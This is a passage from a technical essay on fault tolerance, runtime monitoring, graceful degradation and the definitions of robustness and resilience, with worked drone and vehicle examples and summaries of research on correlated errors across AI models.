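Researchers at LAAS, the laboratory that ran the Dala rover tests, applied diversity to planners, the software that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a robot's goals. A planner relies on a planning model, which describes the available actions, their conditions and their effects. If the model lists an action as taking 10 seconds when it takes 60, a correct search can still produce a plan that fails.

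*Fault tolerant planning* describes a system that detects planning errors in four complementary ways. When it detects an error, the robot plans again with a different model of the same task. To test the system, the researchers introduced mistakes, known as mutations, into the models and ran the real robot software on a simulated robot, with and without the system. It greatly improved reliability without significantly affecting performance.

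Mutations test whether the system can detect a bad plan and switch to another model. They can't measure how often two engineers would make the same mistake in both models. If an experimenter puts a mistake into only one model, the other is guaranteed not to have it. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that in practice both models would often contain the same mistake.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

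The Simplex architecture doesn't need several complex programs that do the same job. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller, and a decision module that switches between them. If commands from the high-performance controller could make the system unsafe, the module puts the high-assurance one in charge, and it can switch back once the danger has passed and the system is stable. The high-assurance controller may perform worse, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that it doesn't have to offer the same functions. This lets engineers keep it simple enough to verify.

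The decision module must switch to the simple controller early enough to keep the vehicle within 1 m of its mark. Suppose the vehicle's motor can reach 0.3 m/s and the wind pushes at up to 0.1 m/s. A faulty controller can then move the vehicle away from its mark at up to 0.4 m/s. If the module checks the offset every 0.1 s and the switch takes another 0.5 s, the vehicle can travel 0.24 m before the simple controller takes effect, so the module must switch whenever the offset exceeds 0.76 m. The simple controller then drives the vehicle back at full speed, bringing it at least 0.2 m closer to the mark every second, even against the wind.

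Switching controllers works for any fault in the complex controller, including a Bohrbug or a badly trained neural network, and the decision module doesn't have to identify the fault. But it depends on the wind staying within its limit and on the sensor and motor working. If the sensor always reads 1 m too low, the module can switch too late or not at all. Engineers also have to design a new switching rule for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes.

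Recovery requires a backup that can handle the situation, as well as a timely switch to it. In the simulated driving tests of *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most of the remaining failures happened after the fallback controller had taken over. The monitor had usually detected the problem, but the fallback couldn't always get the car back on course for its goal in dense traffic or with awkwardly placed checkpoints.

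### When a component runs normally and gives a wrong answer

A neural network that detects pedestrians can miss one and still deliver its output on time and in the right format, without any program crashing or raising an exception. This is a component failure under Avižienis and colleagues' definition, because the network's service is to report the pedestrians who are there. The fault may lie in the training data, the network's design or the specification, and it may be impossible to tell which. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) calls such confident but wrong outputs silent failures.

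Running the same network again on the same image normally gives the same answer, and so does an identical copy. The obvious alternative is to ask a different model, but there is now a good deal of evidence that different language models make the same mistakes:

- In Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models on one set of multiple-choice questions chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choice would give one third. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even if they came from different companies.
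- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.
- A panel of nine models that graded answers was worth only about 2.2 independent votes, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.
- The forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

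These models answered questions rather than steering machines, so the exact figures may not apply to perception or control. But the figures make it hard to justify assuming independence without measuring it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

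Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10% and the errors are independent, both models accept a false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%.

In one of their tests, choosing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, this reduction lowers the joint error only to 3.3%, whereas halving both error rates at the original correlation lowers it to 2.0%. Mixing families also brought little benefit in their measurements, where joint errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal states and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing a more accurate second model may therefore reduce joint errors more than choosing one that differs more from the first.

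A monitor can also look for signs of failure without solving the whole task again. Yang and Wang tested one in a driving simulator, on a network that detects pedestrians. Their rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. The monitor worked partly by checking whether a pedestrian it had been tracking had vanished from the network's output. *TRIM* (2026) found that monitoring a detector over several frames worked better than monitoring it on a single frame.

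Monitors are less dependable on unfamiliar inputs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that rejects images in which a detector is likely to miss a person. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people, compared with 64.3% in all images without the monitor. On six unfamiliar kinds of image, the average with the monitor was 34.2%. Some of these, such as cartoons and tattoos, matter little for driving, but the figure for images with rain, snow or fog was still only 71.4%. Even 84.5% leaves about one person in six undetected. The measure also does not reflect how many images the monitor rejects, and a vehicle needs something else to rely on for each of those.

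Recovery requires more than detecting a failure. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) detected disagreements between different perception models, but its developers had not yet validated the automatic switch to a fallback. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) corrected a perception network's output while a simulated car was driving. The car completed all 54 scenarios safely with perfect perception, but only 9 with the network alone. The correction made 33 of the other 45 scenarios safe (73%). In the remaining 12, the network's errors fell outside the range that the researchers had derived from their data, so the method's mathematical guarantee no longer applied.

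### The need for a specification

A system has to detect a failure before it can recover from it, and detection requires some standard of correct behaviour. Critics object that a system built to such a standard is protected only against failures that somebody described in advance. Kazman and colleagues cite the computer scientist Gerald Jay Sussman, who defines robust systems as ones that behave acceptably in more situations than their designers anticipated. He argues that proving programs correct against formal specifications makes them more brittle.

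The Ariane 5 failure supports this objection. The inertial units shut down after an exception, as their specification required. Yang and Wang's monitor had a similar gap. In the two failures it missed, the network had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and none of the monitor's rules covered that case.

One reply is that recovery needs only a partial specification. The vehicle's decision module needs a rule that an offset above 0.76 m is dangerous, but not a description of how a good controller should behave. This makes the specification shorter and easier to check. It also covers unforeseen causes of failure if they show up in the offset, though it misses unforeseen kinds of harm.

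Some checks can find errors without the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, a program can detect that they share an error without comparing the numbers. The check misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. It found between 5% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the models and the method.

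The Ariane inquiry board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. It also suggested changing how systems respond to exceptions that nobody anticipated. The units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation, which would probably have saved the rocket, since the routine that failed had no purpose in flight. The same policy could be dangerous in another system, because a corrupted estimate may do more harm than no estimate. Designers therefore still have to judge in advance which outputs are worth keeping.

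Avižienis and colleagues avoid part of the objection by counting a mistake in the written specification as a fault, so Ariane's loss fits their definition of failure. That definition helps investigators after an accident, but a monitor can apply only the rules it has. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule after each failure that a monitor misses, but the new rule protects the system only in later runs.

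## Graceful degradation

A system that can't restore its full service may still be able to deliver part of it. Engineers call this graceful degradation, but the term covers two different properties:

- Smooth degradation means that performance falls little by little as conditions worsen or components fail, without a sudden collapse.
- Planned degradation means that the system retreats through reduced services that its designers chose in advance, usually by giving up the least important functions first.

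A torch dims gradually as its battery runs down, although nobody planned this reduced service. If an elevator's dispatching program crashes, the elevator may switch abruptly to a planned fallback in which it stops at every floor.

*Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) defines the smooth kind of graceful degradation for a small neural network that runs on microcontrollers. Its developers trained the network with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. They state as a theorem that such a network degrades gracefully when neurons fail, whereas traditional fault-tolerant systems typically work fully up to some number of failures and then stop. But dropout covered only the two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The output layer had a single neuron,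 and the network has no output if that neuron fails.

### A motor that is slightly too weak

Suppose the vehicle on its line is a hovering drone, and damage limits its motor to 0.08 m/s while the wind pushes at 0.1 m/s. Even at full power, it drifts downwind at 0.02 m/s, whatever its gain, so it takes 50 s to cover the metre between its mark and its limit. If it starts from its usual offset of 0.05 m, it reaches the limit in 47.5 s.

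If the drone keeps trying to hold its position, it fails when the time runs out, but it could switch to landing instead. If the descent takes 20 s, the drone drifts another 0.4 m, so it has to start descending before its offset reaches 0.6 m. That leaves at most 30 s to detect the problem and decide to land. Landing ends the original service, but it puts the drone on the ground inside its limit.

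Whether the drone degrades smoothly depends on the measure:

| Motor's top speed | Offset after an hour in the air | Time from the mark to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 m/s | 0.05 m | never reaches it |
| 0.09 m/s | about 36 m | 100 s |
| 0.08 m/s | about 72 m | 50 s |
| 0.05 m/s | about 180 m | 20 s |
| 0 | 360 m | 10 s |

The time the drone takes to reach the limit shrinks gradually as the motor weakens. But if the task is to stay within 1 m for an hour, the drone can do it with a top speed of 0.1 m/s and can't with 0.099 m/s.

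### Ordering weaker specifications

In *Specifying graceful degradation*, Herlihy and Wing (1991) formalized planned degradation using a relaxation lattice, a collection of specifications that each correspond to a set of constraints. Adding constraints makes the specification stricter. While a program can satisfy all the constraints, it meets its preferred specification. If its environment makes that impossible, it may also behave in ways that are "undesired but tolerated". For instance, a queue normally returns its oldest item, but if another program has locked that item, it may return the oldest unlocked one. Herlihy and Wing also applied the method to crashes, timing anomalies and security breaches.

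For the drone, the two constraints could be that the motor is stronger than the wind and that the position sensor works:

| Constraints that hold | Specification |
|---|---|
| both | stay in the air and within 1 m of the mark |
| only the sensor works | stay within 1 m, in the air or on the ground |
| only the motor is strong enough | stay in the air, anywhere |
| neither | stay in the air or land, anywhere |

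Neither of the two middle specifications is stricter than the other, because one drops the requirement to stay airborne and the other drops the requirement to hold position. The specifications are therefore only partially ordered by strictness.

Weaker specifications are useful because a fault model can turn out to be wrong. *Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) notes that fault-tolerant systems usually assume a maximum number of simultaneous failures. When more occur, the system departs from its specification and may become completely unavailable. The paper recommends graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance. A related patent application, *Gracefully degradable versioned storage systems* (Prabhakaran, Thekkath and Zhou, 2008), describes storage that keeps several versions of its data on different sets of machines. If failures make the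 latest version unavailable, the system delivers the most recent coherent set of older versions. This degradation is both planned and smooth, increasing gradually with the number of failures.

### The probability of each level of service

In the 1970s, two organisations were developing highly reliable aircraft control computers for NASA. If faults reduced the available computing power, these computers were meant to drop tasks, starting with the least critical. An ordinary reliability figure, which only distinguishes working from failed, can't describe such a machine well. Meyer (1980), in *On Evaluating the Performability of Degradable Computing Systems*, set out a measure that can, called performability:

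Perf(B) = P(Y is in B)

Here Y is the system's level of performance over a stated period, and B is any set of levels that interests the engineer.

Suppose one drone has two motors, each with a top speed of 0.08 m/s, and another has a single motor with a top speed of 0.16 m/s. Each motor has a 1% chance of failing completely during the mission, independently of the others. With one motor left, the first drone can't hold its position against the wind, but assume it always lands.

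| Set of levels | Two small motors | One large motor |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its position throughout | 98.01% | 99% |
| Holds its position or lands | 99.99% | 99% |

The drone with one motor is more likely to complete its task, but it is also 100 times more likely to be lost.

*Performability* (Meyer, 1992) uses a telephone network to explain why separate figures for performance and reliability can miss a partial loss of service. The example considers the fraction of calls that the network handles successfully during a busy period. The usual performance figure assumes that no component is faulty, and the usual reliability figure records only whether the fraction ever drops below a threshold. If the threshold is 90% and a fault lowers the fraction from 99% to 95%, neither figure reflects the loss.

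Meyer at first attached a "worth" to each level of performance but separated the two in late 1976. Performability alone therefore doesn't show which drone is better. To compare them, someone has to decide how much worse a landing is than a completed mission, and how much worse a crash is than a landing.

### Counting the combinations that still work

Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, count how many combinations of failed components a system can survive. If each of n components either works or has failed, there are 2ⁿ combinations. A combination is valid if the system can still do its essential job. The score is

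log₂(number of valid combinations) / n

The score is 0 if the system needs every component and 1 if any combination of components gives some useful service. A vehicle with one computer, one motor and two position sensors, either of which is enough, has 3 valid combinations out of 16 and scores 0.40.

The main example is an elevator that serves seven floors and has 91 components. A sensor at each floor detects when the car has arrived. If that sensor fails, a program can work out the same information from a separate sensor that measures the car's position. The elevator scores 0.83 with such programs and 0.77 without them.

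Shelton and Koopman gave each program a default behaviour that requires only its essential inputs and treats the others as advice, instead of writing a response for every combination of failures. For example, the program that controls the elevator's drive motor stops the car at every floor by default. If the dispatching program supplies a desired floor, the car can skip floors where nobody is waiting or getting out. In simulations, the elevator delivered all the passengers under every valid combination of failures they tried, including one in which only the essential components and the floor sensors worked.

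Because the scale is logarithmic, the system scores 0.83 even though only about one combination in 58,000 is valid. Most of the score comes from the 64 optional components, which are mainly buttons, lights and the programs that run them. Twelve others, such as the drive motor and the emergency brake, have no fallback. Adding 91 more indicator lights would raise the score to 0.91 without making any of those twelve less critical. Shelton and Koopman warn that the score may be misleading when the systems being compared differ substantially.

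The score also gives equal weight to likely and unlikely combinations, and it doesn't measure how well the elevator works in each. *Robust Self-Configuring Embedded Systems* also requires smoothness, meaning that combinations that differ in only a few components should differ only slightly in usefulness. The elevator meets this requirement for its lights but not for its drive motor.

### Five truth values for "always"

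Temporal logic lets engineers write requirements about time, such as "the offset is always below 1 m". In its ordinary form, such a requirement is simply true or false. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, rank the ways of violating it:

| Value | When the requirement holds |
|---|---|
| 1111 | at every moment |
| 0111 | at all but a finite number of moments |
| 0011 | infinitely often, but it also fails infinitely often |
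| 0001 | at a finite number of moments |
| 0000 | never |

From left to right, the digits indicate whether the requirement always holds, whether it holds permanently from some point on, whether it keeps holding again and again, and whether it ever holds. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) derives the same five values differently, by replacing "always" with successively weaker operators.

A statement of the form "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" has the value 1111 (fully true) whenever the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's. Otherwise it has the guarantee's value. This rule gives "small violation" a precise meaning. Suppose the assumption is that the wind always stays below 0.1 m/s, and it fails only during a finite number of gusts. Ordinary logic would then permit the drone to do anything, but under this rule the statement is fully true only if the drone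 leaves its 1 m zone at only finitely many moments.

Unlike Rungger and Tabuada's earlier measure, this ranking doesn't require engineers to supply costs or distances, but it is coarse. One lapse and a million lapses both give 0111, and an offset of 1.01 m counts the same as one of 100 m. The values also describe infinite runs, so a finite log that contains a lapse isn't enough to determine whether the final value will be 0111 or 0001.

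The drone with the weak motor shows another limit. If its requirement is to stay in the air and within 1 m of its mark, drifting away forever gives 0001, because the requirement holds only for the first 50 s. Landing also gives 0001. The values rank behaviors by how persistently a requirement holds, so an engineer who prefers landing has to write a separate requirement for it.

The ranking can still help with diagnosis. Tabuada reports a test on a model of a telephone system in which seven of eight requirements were false in ordinary logic. The five-valued logic separated these into four with the value 0001 and three with the value 0011. Checking with five values took between 1.03 and 3.5 times as long as ordinary checking.

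### Functions with no useful partial form

Some functions either work fully or fail. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (Bychkov, 2026) gives each function a minimum acceptable quality and defines its admissible degradation as normal quality minus that minimum. If an elevator's emergency brake needs its full force to stop a falling car, its admissible degradation is zero. The elevator can run without its lights, but it can't compensate for a brake at half force. Designers have to add a spare brake or have the elevator stop running before the brake is needed. Shelton and Koopman suggest using their list of essential components to decide where to spend money on redundancy.

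### Declines that nobody notices

Suppose the drone's motor wears down over a year, and its top speed falls from 0.3 to 0.11 m/s. In a wind of 0.1 m/s, the offset stays at 0.05 m throughout. Then the top speed drops to 0.09 m/s, and the drone reaches its limit within 100 s. The earlier wear didn't affect the drone's position because the motor was still strong enough to counter the wind, so monitoring the position would not have revealed the problem in advance.

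Measuring Bychkov's "disturbance tolerance" would have given the operator a warning. Disturbance tolerance is the strongest disturbance of a given kind that a function can withstand while maintaining its minimum quality. The drone's tolerance fell from 0.3 to 0.11 m/s. Bychkov cautions that even 100% availability in one run doesn't prove a system can withstand the worst disturbance it is meant to tolerate. An operator can measure the drone's tolerance by occasionally running the motor at full speed.

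Smooth degradation can make failures harder to detect. If a neural network loses a little accuracy with each failed neuron, each loss may look like ordinary variation. The system needs an alarm that triggers when accuracy falls to a fixed level, or a direct count of its failed parts.

Output can also get worse while looking normal. A program that requests a map from Prabhakaran and colleagues' storage system may receive last week's version, which is coherent and in the right format. An old map may be fine for a coastline but dangerous for parked cars. The program can check whether the map is recent enough only if the data includes its date. Shelton and Koopman's score doesn't cover this case, because they assume that a failed component produces no output.

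Risvik, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HiLO*, describe such a decline at Microsoft's search engine Bing. A new feature had increased the number of requests to a shared AI model, and a load spike of less than ten minutes then overloaded a data centre that was already near capacity. Each service had a sensible plan for its own overload, but nobody had planned for the product as a whole. The service that ran the model reduced its own work and stayed available, as planned, but other services kept sending it requests. Bing's score for the relevance of search results fell by 1.11 points. The share of repeated queries that returned identical responses fell from about 90% to about 63% and took more than four hours to recover.

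### Recent measurements

HiLO, a Microsoft program, monitors the load on Bing's services and every two minutes chooses one of six states for web search. Each state sets how much work every service should do. Engineers test the states in advance, so they know roughly how each one affects the quality of results. If HiLO itself fails, the services fall back on their own plans.

Risvik and colleagues use five metrics:

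| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | whether basic service continues | above 99.95% in nine traffic surges in January 2026 |
| Quality | mainly the relevance of results | worst drop in those surges 0.425 points, with a target of less than 0.5 |
| Stability | share of repeated queries with identical responses | recovered quickly in a surge to 1.93 times normal peak traffic |
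| Recovery velocity | time until quality and stability return to earlier levels | prompt recovery once the load fell |
| Capacity savings | computing capacity that degradation frees | 36% less processor use by one service in its most degraded state |

The comparison with the earlier incident is encouraging but not controlled, since the overloads differed. Microsoft also ran tests at about twice normal peak traffic in two data centres, with and without HiLO. Relevance fell by at most 0.05 points without HiLO and did not fall with it, and HiLO also reduced the number of queries that returned no results. The gain in relevance was therefore small, but Risvik and colleagues consider these tests less representative than real surges because the load rises gradually and doesn't last long.

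Two minutes between decisions would be far too long for the drone, which has 50 s.

Bychkov combines several functions into one score between 0 and 1:

Ψ = sum over all functions of w × R × T/(T + r)

- w is the function's weight, and the weights add up to 1.
- R is its disturbance tolerance as a fraction of the disturbance it should withstand, capped at 1.
- T is the longest acceptable recovery time.
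- r is the average time it takes to recover after falling below its minimum quality.

Suppose the drone has two functions, holding its position and landing, and the wind never drops. With the weak motor, it never recovers its position, so r is infinite and that function contributes nothing. If landing always works, Ψ equals the weight the engineer gives to landing, so the same drone can score 0.9 or 0.3 depending on that choice. Bychkov also shows that the ranking of designs can depend on which disturbances the engineer includes.

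### Choosing which functions to give up

Glaß, Lukasiewycz and colleagues (2009) note in *Incorporating Graceful Degradation into Embedded System Design* that a fault may leave a random subset of a system's applications running if nobody chooses which ones to keep. They propose a method that optimises the system's structure and behaviour in advance. *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* presents algorithms that generate a program guaranteed to satisfy a given part of its specification, such as the critical requirements, although a person still has to specify which requirements are critical.

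At Bing, the people who run each service propose what it could stop doing, and estimate how much capacity this would free and how much it would reduce quality. Product owners then combine these proposals into states for the whole product. They try each state on a small fraction of users and measure its effect on relevance, revenue and use. In Copilot Search, Bing's conversational search, the first step moves its tab to the right, later steps remove suggestions and other features, and the last hides the tab. Business managers also asked for a way to degrade low-value requests before high-value ones.

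Operators' priorities affect recovery. While one data centre was closed for more than 30 hours, another lacked the capacity to run a demanding model and kept switching between degraded and normal states. Holding it in a degraded state for longer would have been steadier, but Microsoft had set it to retry full service quickly because staying degraded for too long costs more revenue.

The drone's users could disagree in the same way. If it carries a radio relay, the relay's operator may want it to stay in the air until its offset reaches 0.6 m, the last point from which it can land inside the limit. The drone's owner may want it to land sooner, because the wind could strengthen. If the drone began its descent at 0.6 m and drifted at 0.12 m/s, it would move another 0.8 m and land 1.4 m from the mark.

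## Whether robustness includes component failure

Writers disagree about whether robustness includes tolerating component failure. Suppose a drone with a worn motor drifts past its limit in a wind it could once withstand. An engineer could say that the drone is no longer robust to wind, or that it can't tolerate the failure of its motor.

### Internal and external faults

Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which come from outside the system. They call a system dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Their definition of robustness covers a garbled radio message but not a motor that burns out, which is an internal fault. An earlier version from 2001, as quoted by Kazman and colleagues, covered only erroneous input.

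In the same scheme, fault tolerance is a set of methods for keeping a system in service despite faults of any kind, rather than a property like robustness. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie adds a separate property, survivability, which a system has if it stays dependable while faults are active. If a drone loses a motor and still does its job acceptably, that is evidence of survivability but not of robustness.

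Kazman and colleagues include internal failures in robustness. They describe its traditional meaning as the ability to keep working to specification over a long period despite internal failures, faulty inputs or external stresses. Their template for robustness requirements lists hardware failures and software faults alongside invalid inputs and spikes in demand. They also ask for acceptable behaviour in normal conditions over the system's lifetime. They recognise that the word becomes too broad if it also covers adapting to new requirements, because it then cuts across every other quality of the software, such as performance and ease of maintenance. They therefore leave most of that meaning aside.

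In an online entry on the robustness of AI systems, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, by contrast, assign failures in normal operation, including those from wear, to reliability. But they count recovery procedures as a way of achieving robustness if these limit the damage when prevention fails. For example, a chatbot might pass a question it can't handle to a human. By this definition, a motor failure is a matter of reliability if the motor wears out in calm weather, but could be a matter of robustness if a storm overloads it.

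Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, take a position in between. They work at LAAS, the laboratory that tested the Dala rover. They grant that robustness strictly speaking includes fault tolerance, since faults are only one kind of adverse situation. But they think a narrower use is more helpful for autonomous systems:

- Robustness is correct service despite an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change of lighting that affects the sensors.
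- Fault tolerance is correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a broken sensor or a software fault.

### Seventeen definitions in four kinds

Lussier and colleagues started from seventeen definitions of robustness that the Santa Fe Institute had recorded from different sciences. They interpreted them all as the delivery of correct service in possibly adverse situations, then sorted them by the situations they cover:

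- any situation, normal or adverse
- adverse situations in general
- adverse situations that the system's specification lists
- adverse situations beyond those that the specification lists.

Other definitions fit this scheme too. Laprie quotes Tom Anderson's 1985 definition, under which a computing system is robust if it keeps delivering service in conditions beyond its normal domain of operation. This covers adverse situations in general. Sussman's robust systems behave acceptably in more situations than their designers anticipated, so they have to handle unlisted situations.

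A tester has a finite set of situations to test only if the definition of robustness lists them. Robustness to unlisted situations is especially hard to test, because surviving an ice storm no longer counts once ice storms are in the specification. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping the test conditions secret from the designers. Kazman and colleagues recommend exploratory "what if" scenarios, such as asking what would happen if all the processors failed at the same time. They accept that nobody can list every possible failure, and that preparing for increasingly unlikely ones eventually stops being worthwhile.

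The four kinds are sorted by how much the designers foresaw, not by where the trouble comes from. A specification may list a dead motor and omit a sandstorm, or the reverse, so the sorting can't settle whether robustness includes component failure. Lussier and colleagues' own definition uses both criteria, reserving robustness for "implicitly-defined" adverse situations that arise from the environment. Read literally, this excludes the vehicle's tolerance of any wind up to 0.1 m/s, which is external but explicitly specified.

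### Reasons for separating and joining them

The argument for separating robustness from fault tolerance is that they address problems with different causes, which need different methods and tests. A manufacturer can estimate how often a motor fails by running many motors, but can't count the obstacles that a robot might meet. Methods that help with one problem may not help with the other, since a second identical computer doesn't reduce the effect of wind and a high controller gain doesn't make up for a dead sensor. Lussier and colleagues associate fault tolerance mainly with detecting errors and recovering through redundancy. They associate robustness with using different means for the same function, compensating for uncertainty, and making new decisions when a plan fails.

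The methods for robustness and fault tolerance overlap, though. Lussier and colleagues list detecting obstacles with a camera, a laser sensor and a bumper as a robustness mechanism, because each makes up for the limits of the others. Under fault tolerance, they list the laser and bumper taking over if the camera fails. Moving to a safe state appears under both headings. They also compare one robustness mechanism, replacing a failed task with an alternative, to the recovery blocks that protect against software faults.

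The tests for the two differ more clearly. Engineers test tolerance of the environment by changing the machine's surroundings, and fault tolerance by breaking parts of the machine. Passing one test is no evidence that the machine would pass the other.

The argument for joining the two is that users see only the service. A passenger whose car leaves the road gains nothing from learning that the cause was a sensor fault and not fog. Adverse conditions and component failures can also occur together, and separate tests don't cover the combination. Suppose the vehicle on its line has a gain of 2 per second and a spare motor that takes 5 s to start:

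| Test | Greatest offset | Within 1 m? |
|---|---|---|
| Wind of 0.3 m/s, all parts working | 0.15 m | yes |
| Wind of 0.1 m/s, motor stops | 0.55 m | yes |
| Wind of 0.3 m/s, motor stops | 1.65 m | no |

A supplier who ran only the first two tests could truthfully report that the vehicle withstands a wind of 0.3 m/s and the loss of its motor. Using a separate word for each helps engineers choose methods, but the buyer also needs a test of wind and motor loss at the same time.

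### Four cases on the boundary

Suppose dust settles on the lens of a robot's camera. Lussier and colleagues treat a change of lighting as part of the environment and a sensor malfunction as a fault, and a dirty lens resembles both. They admit that the line is hard to draw for input and output devices and leave the problem open. Under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, the dust is an external fault, but the camera's resulting failure to deliver clear pictures is an internal fault of the robot. The software receives blurred pictures whether the cause is dust or fog. A robot with two cameras may be able to tell the difference, since fog normally blurs both views while dust may cover only one lens. The difference matters because fog may clear by itself, but the robot has to clean a dusty lens or use the other camera.

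Lussier and colleagues classify a flat tyre as a fault in the robot's resources, although a nail on the road may have caused it. The distinction between robustness and fault tolerance works well here because it separates two tasks, making a tyre that resists nails (robustness) and making a robot that can drive on after a puncture (fault tolerance). An engineer can test the first by driving over nails and counting the punctures, and the second by letting the air out and checking whether the robot finishes its route.

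A failed cloud service is harder to classify. A delivery robot might get its routes from a remote server and fall back on a stored map when the server is down. Avižienis and colleagues treat service providers as part of a system's environment, along with infrastructure such as satellite positioning, power and communication links. If the system is the robot alone, the outage is an external fault, and the stored map makes the robot robust. If a company sells the robot and server as one product, the server is a component, and the map lets the product tolerate an internal fault.

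The boundary can affect what a contract covers. If the contract requires robustness only in the narrow sense, the requirement no longer covers server failures once the supplier builds the server into the product, even though the robot behaves exactly as before.

With a team of robots, one robot's failure is an internal fault of the team and an event in the environment of every other robot. The damage depends on how the robots work together. Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, distinguish three ways:

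- In coordination, the robots mainly avoid getting in each other's way or duplicating work. If one of ten warehouse robots stops without blocking the others, the team moves about 10% fewer boxes.
- In cooperation, the robots achieve more together than separately, but may need a minimum number. If they pass messages along a chain to a base station, the loss of one can cut off every robot beyond it.
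- In collaboration, the robots have different abilities that the task requires. If a team searches a forest with one drone and five ground vehicles, losing the drone costs it the whole view from above.

An engineer can find these differences only by removing robots from the working team, not by testing each robot alone. Which robots the engineer removes may matter more than how many.

### Robustness and resilience

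Many writers now use "resilience" for some of what others call robustness. Prorok and colleagues counted papers in a large engineering database by keyword. Between 2000 and 2021, the yearly number of papers on resilience rose from 150 to over 2,200, while the number on robustness rose from just under 5,000 to over 17,000.

Prorok and colleagues define robustness as withstanding adverse conditions without any change to the system's structure. It concerns parameter changes and disturbances of limited size. They define resilience as withstanding unexpected conditions and unmodelled disturbances, which involves transforming the whole system, for example through reconfiguration or growth. Robust methods are meant to keep the system efficient, while resilient methods are meant to keep it functioning at all.

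This definition uses two criteria, whether the structure changes and whether the designers foresaw the disturbance, and they can conflict. When a vehicle switches to its spare motor, its structure changes, but the designers planned for this failure. The switch therefore fits neither definition neatly, although it is one of the most common forms of recovery from component failure.

Chamon, Amice and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Control*, use a different criterion. In their words, robust systems are "hard to break" and resilient systems are "easy to fix". Their mathematical version starts with a robust controller, which chooses the plan z with the lowest cost J(z) that satisfies

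Pr[g(z, Ξ) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ

- g measures by how much the plan violates a requirement. For the vehicle, it is the offset minus 1 m.
- Ξ is the disturbance, which is random.
- δ is the probability of violation that the designer accepts.

A resilient controller may relax the requirement by an amount s that depends on the disturbance ξ that actually occurs:

g(z, ξ) ≤ s(ξ)

If s is 0.4 m for a certain disturbance, the vehicle may stray up to 1.4 m from its mark when that disturbance occurs. If s is zero for every disturbance, the controller is robust in the worst-case sense.

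Chamon and colleagues' model treats component failure like any other disturbance. A disturbance can take away an actuator's entire range, as when a motor fails. If the vehicle still keeps to its 1 m limit after losing a motor, they would call it robust to that loss. If no plan can keep to the limit, a robust controller has no solution, whereas a resilient one relaxes the limit to save part of the mission.

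To choose s, Chamon and colleagues assign a cost to violations. They relax a requirement until relaxing it further would lower the control cost by only as much as it raises the violation cost, after multiplying the violation cost by the probability of the disturbance. The method therefore allows larger violations for rarer failures. Suppose each extra metre lowers the control cost by 6 units, and straying s metres beyond the limit costs 100s² units. For a failure with a probability of 10%, the expected violation cost is 10s², which grows at a rate of 20s, so the best s is 0.3 m. If the probability is 5%, the best s is 0.6 m.

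However, such a controller may also relax a requirement that it could have fully met during a mild disturbance. Chamon and colleagues therefore treat resilience as a complement to robustness, and robustness may be the only sensible choice for critical requirements.

Zhao, Rieger and Zhu (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems*, use "fault tolerance" mainly for anticipated failures with internal causes, such as fatigue and corrosion; "robustness" for a prescribed set of uncertainties; and "resilience" for unpredictable external events such as cyberattacks. They recommend robust design for likely events and resilient mechanisms for unlikely ones, because robustness to everything would cost too much.

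Zhao and colleagues call a system (T, D)-resilient to an attack if it recovers within time T and afterwards has lost at most D of its performance. The measure would work equally well for a failed component. Suppose a vehicle normally holds an offset of 0.05 m, and after a sensor fails it settles within 3 s at 0.1 m. Then T is 3 s and D is 0.05 m, but the vehicle might have strayed 2 m before settling. Zhao and colleagues mention the greatest loss during the response as a separate measure, which would matter more for this vehicle.

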